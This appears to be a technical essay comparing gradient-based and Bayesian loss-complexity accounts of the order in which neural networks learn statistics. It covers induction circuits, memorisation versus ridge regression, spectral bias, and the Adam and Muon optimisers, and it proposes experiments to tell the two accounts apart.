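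The induction circuit then lets the model copy patterns from earlier in the same text. Suppose the name "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and has appeared once. At the next "D", a second-layer head attends to the "urs" that followed the earlier "D" and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. It can do this because a first-layer head has marked each position with the token before it. As the circuit formed, the model's predictions late in a text improved relative to those near the start. The heads involved had begun to read from one another's outputs before step 6,500, when their attention patterns had not yet changed measurably.

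The same first four stages appeared in five runs with different random seeds. In three of the runs, the last stage split in two. The boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve, how closely the checkpoints are spaced, and how flat a stretch must be to count as a plateau. The researchers chose the behavioural measures after finding the stages, in order to explain them, and found nothing to report in the last stage. The bigram result is the most convincing match because the measure has a clear minimum close to a boundary that the researchers set without using it.

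They also trained a much smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, to fit linear functions from examples given in its input. It first learned to predict zero, the best prediction that ignores the examples, and later learned to use them. For this model, ordinary measures of curvature showed only one of the four boundaries visible in the LLC, so the LLC estimates contain information that curvature alone does not.

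### Ridge regression against memorised functions

Carroll and colleagues ran the most direct test of the tradeoff, using transformers that could either apply ridge regression or memorise the M functions in their training data. Both predictors have known formulas, so the researchers could calculate their losses exactly and track how closely each transformer matched each predictor.

The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps. The functions had eight inputs, and each sequence contained 16 examples. Throughout training, they measured the loss on functions that were not in the training data. Because memorisation, unlike ridge regression, does not work on new functions, the step with the lowest loss on these functions shows roughly when a transformer shifted from ridge regression to memorisation.

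| M | Lowest loss on new functions at step | Solution at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | Memorising |
| 32 | 3,180 | Memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | Memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | Memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | Between the two |
| 362 | 28,300 | Ridge regression |
| Unlimited | 150,000 | Ridge regression |

The turn came later as M increased from 16 to 128, as the account predicts. But a network might need more steps simply because it has more functions to memorise. The loss and the LLC, which the team measured separately, are stronger evidence.

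As predicted, the gap in loss between the two predictors shrank as M grew, and the estimated LLC of transformers that ended up memorising initially rose with M. This LLC passed that of ridge regression at about the value of M where the temporary ridge stage first appeared, as the account requires.

Above M = 32, though, the LLC of the memorising transformers stopped rising, which the researchers did not expect. They suggest that these transformers may only have approximated full memorisation. Some sampling runs for small M had also not fully settled, although the remaining drift was mostly below 2%.

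For large M, the team could not test whether memorising is much more complex than ridge regression, because no transformer with M of 362 or more reached the memorising solution.

Carroll and colleagues looked for evidence on why these transformers never switched to memorising, as the Bayesian prediction says they eventually should:

- The transformers may have been too small to memorise enough functions. Smaller ones did stop memorising at slightly lower values of M, which fits this explanation.
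- They may have needed more training. With M at 182 or 256, the loss was still falling very slowly at the end. But near the threshold, the turn away from ridge regression came within about the first 30,000 steps, which left plenty of time for a later switch.
- They may have lost the ability to change. The threshold roughly coincides with a stage at which the LLC falls in every model. In the earlier regression transformer, many weights shrank to zero during a similar fall, which could make further learning difficult.

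None of these explanations is established.

The LLC within each run gives mixed support. For some intermediate values of M, the estimate rose sharply at about the time the transformer shifted towards memorising. For larger intermediate values, the rise was weaker or absent. In those runs, the shift overlapped with the general fall in the LLC, which may have hidden any rise.

### Policies of increasing complexity

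Elliott and colleagues tested the same prediction in an agent that learns from rewards. Their grid had 11 by 11 open cells, giving only 14,520 combinations of agent and goal positions, so they could calculate the agent's regret exactly instead of estimating it from sample episodes. The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers.

Across 25 runs with the same settings, the LLC rose with each change of policy:

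| Policy | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the top-left corner, through the goal if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the goal | 329 | 85 |

These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. The researchers chose these settings because they gave the highest proportion of runs with both changes of policy, so the table shows results under favourable conditions.

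Some agents skipped the middle policy when rewards lost little value with time and the goal was more often in a random place. An agent that found the goal after T steps earned a reward of g^(T−1), where g is the discount factor. Shortening a route from 30 steps to 20 raises the reward from 0.41 to 0.56 if g is 0.97, but only from 0.75 to 0.83 if g is 0.99. The middle policy improves on the first by wasting fewer steps, so its advantage is smaller when g is close to 1. Under the switching condition, the agent can then go straight to the third policy, much as the posterior can skip a bigram table that barely improves on unigrams. Gradients could also explain the skipping, because a smaller gain in reward produces a weaker gradient towards the middle policy.

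### When complexity falls

The LLC sometimes falls during training. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, as the first part of the induction circuit was forming. In their regression transformer, it fell from about step 40,000 to step 320,000. It fell similarly in the models of Carroll and colleagues towards the end of training. In every run of the grid experiment, the LLC estimate declined gradually after the agent learned to go straight to the goal.

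The simple tradeoff predicts neither this nor grokking, because in both cases the posterior should have favoured the simpler solution all along. Hoogland and colleagues point out that lowering the LLC at constant loss does reduce the free energy, so the direction of the change is compatible with the theory. The timing still needs explaining, and they call a full account of these stages an open problem.

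One plausible explanation is that SGD first reaches an unnecessarily complex version of a solution and then simplifies it. Elliott and colleagues interpret their result this way because the agent's policy hardly changed while the LLC fell. In the regression transformer, a large fraction of the weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this accounts for part of the fall in the LLC.

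The fall in the language model's estimated complexity is harder to explain. They suggest that interactions between attention heads may be responsible, but they do not identify a mechanism. The stage appeared with all five seeds, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one run. The fall could still reflect a change in how well the estimator works away from a minimum. Whatever the cause, the model was learning to use more context while its estimated LLC fell, so a rising LLC is not a reliable sign that a network is moving on to longer patterns.

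### Complexity at a known order of statistics

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the same five stages but includes patterns with gaps in the second, such as "neither" followed some words later by "nor". The second stage therefore mixes several orders and distances, which the LLC cannot separate by itself. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that such measurements do not identify which computation underlies a change in geometry, so researchers still have to examine the model's behaviour and internal parts.

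Nearly all the evidence from training is also correlational. Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to show that changes in the LLC cause changes in behaviour, or the reverse. *Patterning* (2026) moves towards intervention by treating the LLC as a quantity to steer, on the grounds that it determines which of several equally accurate solutions the posterior favours. Applying this approach to n-grams would require two solutions of different order with equal loss on the training data, which ordinary text is unlikely to provide.

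No study appears to have measured the LLC of language-model solutions that use statistics up to exactly order k, for a series of values of k. The checkpoint at step 900 comes close for bigrams, but its predictions still differ from the bigram frequencies by 0.3 nats, and the later stages mix orders. The parameter settings that Varre and colleagues constructed are better candidates because each predicts from a context of known length. However, they become exactly stationary only in the limit as the weights grow without bound, whereas the LLC describes the neighbourhood of a minimum at finite weights.

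## Tests that could tell the two accounts apart

The gradient account and the loss–complexity account make the same prediction for most of the orderings in images and text, so observing the order does not favour either. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the gradients without changing the complexity of the solutions, or train networks on data for which the accounts predict different orders.

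### Why the accounts usually agree

A small language model shows where the agreement comes from. It gives token v after token u the probability

p(v | u) ∝ exp(b_v + W_uv)

The bias b_v is the same after every token, while each preceding token u has its own row of weights. The biases alone can represent any unigram frequencies, and the rows let the model represent bigram frequencies too. If P denotes the true frequencies and the loss is the average of −log p, the gradients are

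∂L/∂b_v = Σ_u P(u) [p(v | u) − P(v | u)]

∂L/∂W_uv = P(u) [p(v | u) − P(v | u)]

Errors from every context in the data update the bias, but a row is updated only by errors from its own context, in proportion to how often that context occurs.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens and every parameter starts at zero, so the model gives each token a probability of 0.01. Suppose also that v makes up 5% of all tokens but 30% of the tokens after u, and that u makes up 1% of the text. The gradient on v's bias is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. The gradient on v's entry in u's row is 0.01 × (0.01 − 0.30) = −0.0029, about 14 times smaller. SGD therefore fits the unigram frequencies first. Once the biases match those frequencies, errors from different contexts cancel in the gradients on the biases but not in those on the rows, so the rows go on to learn bigrams, usually starting with the most frequent preceding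 tokens.

The Bayesian count gives the same order. Each row has 99 free parameters, as in the frequency tables, but it reduces the loss only after its own token. If it saves D_u nats each time u occurs, the posterior should start to use the row when

nP(u) D_u > (99/2) log(nP(u))

The frequency P(u) multiplies both n here and the gradient above. If u were 100 times rarer, the row would need 100 times as many samples under one account and about 100 times as many steps under the other.

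The two accounts still agree if we remove the biases. Each row then has to learn the common frequencies separately, so we have no reason to expect SGD to go through a unigram stage. We have no reason to expect one in the posterior either, because a bigram table with equal rows is no less complex than any other. With the biases, unigrams come first under both accounts because all contexts share the parameters that represent them.

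### Spectral bias and the prior

Spectral bias separates the LLC from the other parts of the Bayesian calculation. Suppose the target contains a wave with coefficient c, the model uses coefficient a for that wave, and the data contain Gaussian noise of variance σ². If we scale the waves to have an average square of 1, a wrong coefficient adds (a − c)²/(2σ²) to the loss in nats. For a network near its linear approximation, random initial weights give a an approximately Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance κ, where κ is the kernel eigenvalue for that frequency. Taking this distribution as the prior, the wave contributes the factor

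Z = ∫ exp(−n(a − c)²/(2σ²)) · exp(−a²/(2κ)) / √(2πκ) da

For large n, the first exponential is a narrow bump around a = c with area √(2πσ²/n), and the prior hardly changes across it. Multiplying the area by the prior density at c and taking minus the logarithm gives

F ≈ ½ log n + c²/(2κ) + ½ log(κ/σ²)

Every wave has one coefficient and therefore an LLC of ½, so every frequency adds the same ½ log n. The preference for low frequencies comes from the prior, through the other two terms, which depend on the eigenvalue κ and do not grow with n. If c = 1 and κ = 1/k² at frequency k, the term c²/(2κ) is 12.5 at frequency 5 and 1,250 at frequency 50. The term containing the logarithm of κ reduces this gap by only 2.3.

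The prior also sets the order of learning. On average over the noise, the posterior mean of the coefficient is

a = c · nκ / (nκ + σ²)

With σ² = 10, the posterior has learned half of the frequency-5 wave after 250 samples and half of the frequency-50 wave after 25,000. The approximation for F becomes accurate only when nκ is much larger than σ², and by then the posterior has learned most of the wave.

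So the LLC alone does not produce spectral bias, at least in this linear model. A network that learns its own features may need more parameters to represent rapidly varying functions, and the LLC could then contribute to the bias. The loss–complexity account can accommodate the linear case only through the lower-order terms that Carroll and colleagues assume cancel between solutions.

Gradient descent learns the waves in the same order here, because the error in each one shrinks as exp(−κt). The two accounts make different predictions if we change the prior. Each wave's coefficient is a = √κ·w, where w is the weight that gradient descent adjusts. If we give w a prior variance of 1/κ instead of 1, every coefficient has the same prior variance, and the posterior learns all frequencies at the same sample size. Gradient descent started from weights drawn from this new prior still reduces the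 error at rate κ, so it still learns low frequencies first. This test would be harder to interpret in a real network, because changing the distribution of the initial weights also changes the gradients.

### Rescaling the inputs

We can also change the speed of SGD without changing the posterior. We infer this from results about each account separately, and no published study seems to have tested it.

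One test is to multiply every input x by an invertible matrix M before training. The first layer of a fully connected network computes Wx, so it can undo the change exactly with weights WM⁻¹. Every original solution therefore has a counterpart with the same outputs and the same loss. Going from W to WM⁻¹ is a smooth, reversible change of parameters, and Lau and colleagues proved that such changes leave the LLC unchanged. The main terms of the free energy formula therefore predict that solutions will appear in the same order as before.

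SGD behaves differently. The matrix M affects the gradient on the new weights, and it affects the output again when those weights act on the new inputs. In terms of the original weights, each step becomes

ΔW = −η (∂L/∂W) MᵀM

If M multiplies one coordinate by 10, SGD adjusts the weights on that coordinate 100 times as fast.

For example, consider a linear regression where y = 3x₁ + x₂ plus noise, and x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1. Each input needs one weight, but using x₁ reduces the squared error nine times as much, so the main terms of the free energy favour using x₁ first. If we multiply x₂ by 10 without changing y, the losses and LLCs of the solutions stay the same. However, gradient descent now corrects its weight on x₂ 100 times as fast as its weight on x₁, so it learns x₂ first.

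The invariance depends on several conditions:

- The first layer must be free to take any weights. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so it cannot undo an arbitrary M. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, changes which solution has the lowest penalised loss.
- The network must not normalise its inputs in a way that removes the effect of M.
- The initial weights must change to WM⁻¹ too, so that both networks start out computing the same function.
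- The prior must change with the weights. If it does not, it favours functions that rely on the amplified inputs, since these need smaller weights.

The last condition matters a great deal in the regression example. With noise of variance 100 and a prior variance of 1 on each weight, the posterior mean recovers half the weight on x₁ after 100 samples, but half the weight on the amplified x₂ after one. A Bayesian learner with a fixed prior would therefore reverse the order in which it learns the two weights, as gradient descent does. If we transform the prior as well, the posterior over functions stays the same at every sample size, so any change in the order must come from the optimiser.

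Experimenters would also have to measure the LLC carefully. The sampler's pull towards the checkpoint depends on distances between weights, so the estimate can change even when the true value does not.

The closest evidence comes from Ricci and colleagues, who found that strengthening a few waves greatly speeds up learning from phases. In their synthetic task, this change is an invertible linear map, so it comes close to the test described here, but they kept the neuron's weight vector at length 1, which violates the first condition. With photographs, they set the amplitudes separately for each image, which is not a linear map.

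### Adam and rare tokens

Changing the optimiser does not change the network, the data or the posterior. Simon and colleagues report that optimiser settings affect the path of training as well as its speed. If these settings also change the order of learning, then loss and complexity alone cannot determine that order.

Belrose and colleagues found that networks trained with AdamW learn lower moments before higher ones. This is a problem for a crude gradient account, in which parameters with larger gradients learn first. In the small language model above, an optimiser that removed all differences in gradient size would move the biases and the rows at the same speed, and the unigrams would lose most of their head start.

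A refined account replaces the raw gradient with the optimiser's average update. On this account, the network can still learn low-order statistics first even where signals of different orders reach separate weights, because Adam does not remove all differences in gradient size when it trains on small batches. Suppose one batch in 100 contains a rare token, and the gradient on that token's row is g in that batch and zero in the others. The average gradient is g/100, and the root mean square is g/10. Adam divides the average by roughly the root mean square, so its average step is a tenth of what it would be for a token in every batch, provided its running averages cover many batches. With SGD, the average step is a hundredth of what it would be for a token in every batch.

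Experiments on rare words are consistent with this. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) found that under gradient descent the loss falls more slowly on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Adam and optimisers that use only the sign of each gradient are less sensitive to frequency. The researchers reproduced the effect in transformers, in convolutional networks for images and in linear models. They also proved that, for a linear softmax model, gradient descent with very small steps converges slowly on rare classes, while sign descent does not.

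The choice of optimiser therefore affects how long a network takes to learn rare tokens, even though it doesn't change the loss or the LLC of any solution. This supports the gradient account of why frequency affects learning speed. It is weaker evidence about why networks learn low-order statistics first, because Kunstner and colleagues compared rare words with common ones rather than single tokens with longer patterns.

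### Muon and the order of strengths

Muon, an optimiser that developers have recently begun to use for language models, removes differences in gradient size more thoroughly. For each weight matrix, it splits the gradient G into directions of different strengths using the singular value decomposition G = USVᵀ. It then discards the strengths in S and updates the weights using UVᵀ, so every direction present in the gradient gets a step of the same size. In practice, it also uses momentum and only approximates UVᵀ.

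Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared a simplified Muon with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network. This network learns the covariance between inputs and targets, which also splits into directions of different strengths. Let λ be the true strength of one direction and θ the strength the network has learned so far. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give equations for θ under three kinds of training, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and initial weights that line up with the directions. The table applies these equations to two directions, with λ = 9 and λ = 1, both starting from θ = 0.0001. Time units differ between rows.

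| Training | Equation for dθ/dt | Time to learn half of λ = 9 | Time to learn half of λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | θ(λ − θ) | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Muon, all data at every step | √θ until θ reaches λ | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Muon, very noisy batches | √θ (λ − θ) | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Gradient descent learns the strong direction first and the weak one much later. Muon on the full data strengthens both directions at the same rate, and the weak one finishes first because its final strength is lower.

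The loss–complexity account should predict that the network learns the strong direction first in all three rows. Each direction adds one rank to the network's weight matrices and so should add about the same complexity, but the strong direction reduces the loss much more. The result for full-data Muon therefore counts against the idea that loss and complexity determine the order regardless of the optimiser. Supporters of the account could reply that they claim only that SGD resembles Bayesian inference, but they would then need to explain why Muon does not.

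Noise restores the usual order because it makes the update depend on gradient size again. For a single number instead of a matrix, Muon's rule reduces to a fixed-size step whose direction depends only on the gradient's sign. If the true gradient is 0.3 and the noise has standard deviation 1, the sign is right 62% of the time, so the average step is 0.24 of a full one. If the true gradient is 0.1, the sign is right 54% of the time and the average step is 0.08. These average steps are again almost proportional to the gradients. If the noise had standard deviation 0.01, both gradients would produce full steps.

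Gradient descent learns the strong direction first even without noise, so this is not clear support for the Bayesian view, in which an optimiser needs noise to sample from a posterior. Jacobs and Burkholz also find that the effect persists with noise of infinite variance, which is far from what sampling a posterior would require. They acknowledge that their noisy equation produces shorter delays than their experiments, possibly because it assumes equal noise in every direction, and they show that adding layers lengthens the delays.

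Their evidence from large networks is less direct. A vision transformer trained with Muon on ImageNet ended up with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many directions its weight matrices really use, when the batches were smaller. The effect was tiny in a language model with 162 million parameters, where quadrupling the batch size at a fixed learning rate raised the total effective rank by 0.6%. These measurements also describe the networks at the end of training, so they don't show the order in which the networks learned.

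### Faint pixels and shared structure

Dragutinović and colleagues also compared the optimisers on MNIST images that a network could classify either by the shape of the digit or by the position of one bright pixel. They added the pixel to every training image, at a position that depended on the digit. To find out which cue a network used, they tested it on images whose pixel indicated the wrong digit.

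A convolutional network trained with SGD relied on the shape for much longer than one trained with Muon. By the end of training, the SGD network still relied more on the shape, while the Muon network relied more on the added pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD produced better accuracy on images without it, and when the pixel was bright, Muon did.

The SGD result is hard for the loss–complexity account to explain. The pixel predicts the label perfectly, and a rule based on ten positions sounds simpler than one that recognises handwriting. If so, the posterior should have favoured the pixel from the start. But nobody appears to have measured the LLC of the two solutions, and a convolutional network may find it hard to represent a rule that depends on exact position. The gradient account easily explains the effect of brightness, since a brighter pixel produces a larger gradient while carrying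 the same information about the label.

In a different experiment, the same team gave a linear network seven sources of input and seven kinds of output, joined by one shared hidden layer. Every combination required the same simple mapping, but training covered only 14 of the 49. With SGD, the network also worked on the unseen combinations, and its hidden layer had a rank of about four, the smallest that the task allows. With simplified Muon on small batches, it failed on the unseen combinations and its hidden layer had a much higher rank. Both solutions had essentially no training error, so a Bayesian preference for low complexity should favour the SGD solution, but it does not explain why Muon reached a different one. Muon's failure also shows that small batches do not always restore its bias towards simple solutions.

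None of these experiments compares means with covariances, or covariances with higher cumulants. In the linear network, the strong and weak directions are both covariances. The pixel and the shape of a digit both change the class means. A direct test would repeat the experiments of Belrose and colleagues with Muon, using both very large and small batches. If the refined gradient account is right, large batches should weaken the tendency to learn lower moments first wherever signals of different orders produce separate directions in the gradient.

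Natural gradient descent would be an even better test. In linear regression, it reduces every error pattern at the same rate, whatever the scale of the inputs. The posterior stays the same, so if the gradient account is right, much of the usual order should disappear without any change in the posterior. No one seems to have published a test of how natural gradient descent affects the order in which networks learn moments or n-grams.

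### Networks found without gradients

Belrose and colleagues also summarise two studies of whether gradients are needed at all. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis estimated how likely each function was to appear if you drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data perfectly. They found a good correlation with how likely SGD was to find that function. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues found that several methods without gradients, including plain random sampling, also produced networks that worked on new data.

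These results support the idea that good, simple solutions occupy a large share of parameter space. They therefore help the loss–complexity account explain which solution training reaches. But they are not evidence about the order in which SGD learns, because a randomly drawn network has no earlier checkpoints.

Random sampling could produce an order if experimenters lowered the permitted loss in stages. They would first keep every network whose loss was slightly better than chance, then only those below a lower threshold, and so on, testing at each stage which statistics the remaining networks used. If most networks at the first stage used only class means, and covariances became common at the next, the volume of parameter space would produce the same order without any gradients. SGD could still follow that order for a different reason.

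The method is practical only for small problems. If a random network were equally likely to produce any labelling of 20 examples in two classes, only about one network in a million would label them all correctly. Random networks' bias toward simple functions improves these odds when the correct labelling is simple, but not enough to make the method practical for ordinary image or text data.

### Are frequent patterns learned first?

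Biderman and colleagues raise a third possibility, a bias towards frequent patterns. They suggest it could unify the distributional and spectral biases, but do not test it. Frequency also matters in both of the main accounts, as the small language model shows. The third view differs from them by claiming that a pattern's order has no effect of its own once we account for how often the pattern occurs.

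An artificial language could test this by making an informative three-token pattern more common than an informative pair. Let each text have three tokens, the last of which is X or Y:

- In 80% of texts, the first two tokens are each P or Q at random. If they match, the last token is X with probability 0.9, and if they differ, it is Y with probability 0.9.
- In 10% of texts, the first token is N and the second is A or B at random. After A the last token is X with probability 0.9, and after B it is Y with probability 0.9.
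- In the other 10%, the first two tokens are both N, and the last is X or Y at random.

The triple PPX makes up 18% of texts and the pair AX only 4.5%. The pairs inside the triple don't help predict whether X or Y comes next, since both are equally likely after P alone and after Q alone. Under the frequency view, a network should therefore learn the triples first.

The loss–complexity account predicts that the network will learn the triples first, if we store each rule in a table. The triples need four free probabilities and the pairs need two, so the triples are twice as complex, but they reduce the loss by eight times as much. The gradient account predicts that the pairs will come first, if the network starts with small weights and has to multiply several of them together to combine two tokens. The triples are eight times as common, but that would not make up for a gradient that starts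 out 100 times weaker.

We could test the frequency view against the loss–complexity account by lowering the probability of the rule for triples from 0.9 to 0.55. PPX would still make up 11% of texts, but learning the triples would reduce the loss only about a ninth as much as learning the pairs.

| Rule for triples | Frequency view | Loss–complexity account | Gradient account |
|---|---|---|---|
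| Strong (0.9) | Triples first | Triples first | Pairs first |
| Weak (0.55) | Triples first | Pairs first | Pairs first |

The complexities in a real network would differ from those in the table, so experimenters would need to measure them before trusting the middle column. They would also need a clearer definition of frequency before testing the frequency view on images, because a covariance is an average over all images rather than something that occurs in only some of them.

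### An experiment with opposite predictions

A more decisive experiment would compare SGD checkpoints directly with samples from the posterior, on data where the low-order signal is complex and the high-order signal is simple. For example, let the target be

y = (x₁ + … + x₅₀)/√50 + z₁z₂z₃ + noise

where every input is +1 or −1 at random and the noise has variance 100. The linear part and the product contribute equally to the variance of y. A learner can find the linear part from covariances between y and single inputs, but it can find the product only from a fourth-order moment, the average of y z₁z₂z₃.

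Take a model built to match this target:

f = w₁x₁ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + (u₁z₁)(u₂z₂)(u₃z₃)

The linear part has 50 weights and an LLC of 25. The product has an LLC of ½, because its three weights affect the output only through u₁u₂u₃.

Gradient descent learns the linear part first. In suitable units, the error in each linear weight w halves every 0.7 units of time. If each u starts at 0.01, its initial gradient is only about 0.01², so learning the product of the u's takes about 100 units of time.

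The posterior learns the product first. Once n is large enough that the prior matters little, a model drawn from the posterior has a mean squared error of about 200/n in the product and 10,000/n in the linear part. The true value of each part has a mean square of 1, and the error falls to half of that after about 400 samples for the product and 20,000 for the linear part. The prior puts a lot of weight on values of u₁u₂u₃ near zero, which could delay the product somewhat, but not enough to reverse the order.

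In this hand-built model, the order of learning under gradient descent differs from the order in the posterior. Whether the same happens in a network that has to learn to compute the product is an open question. A suitable test would use a network that adds the outputs of two branches, one a single linear layer for the x's and the other a small ReLU network that receives only the z's. An ordinary fully connected network would not be suitable, because each neuron that helped to compute the product would also need precise weights on the 50 irrelevant inputs, which would make the product more complex than the linear part. With eight hidden neurons, the ReLU branch has 41 parameters, and since an LLC cannot exceed half the number of parameters, its LLC is at most 20.5. Using 200 x's instead of 50 would give the linear branch an LLC of 100.

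Experimenters could then save checkpoints during SGD, draw networks from the posterior at a series of sample sizes, and measure how well each branch matches its part of the target. But many samplers follow the gradient, so a short run from small weights could get stuck before it finds the product, and then show SGD's order instead of the posterior's. To check for this, experimenters could start some runs from an untrained network and others from a fully trained one, and use only the sample sizes where both sets of runs agree.

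A second version of the experiment would multiply the z's by 20 and divide the initial weights on them by 20, which leaves the starting function unchanged. Transforming the prior in the same way leaves the posterior over functions unchanged. In the hand-built model, the rescaling makes the product's weights learn 400 times as fast, which shortens the wait from 100 units of time to 0.25, so gradient descent learns the product before the linear part. If training also reversed the order in the two-branch network, but samples from its posterior kept the original order, that would be strong evidence that the order comes from the gradient.

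Such a result would not refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis of Chen and colleagues, which compares only two solutions at a time. If we ignore every other solution, the posterior can switch from the linear part alone to both parts at some sample size, as gradient descent can during training. It can also switch from the product alone to both parts, so the hypothesis allows either order.
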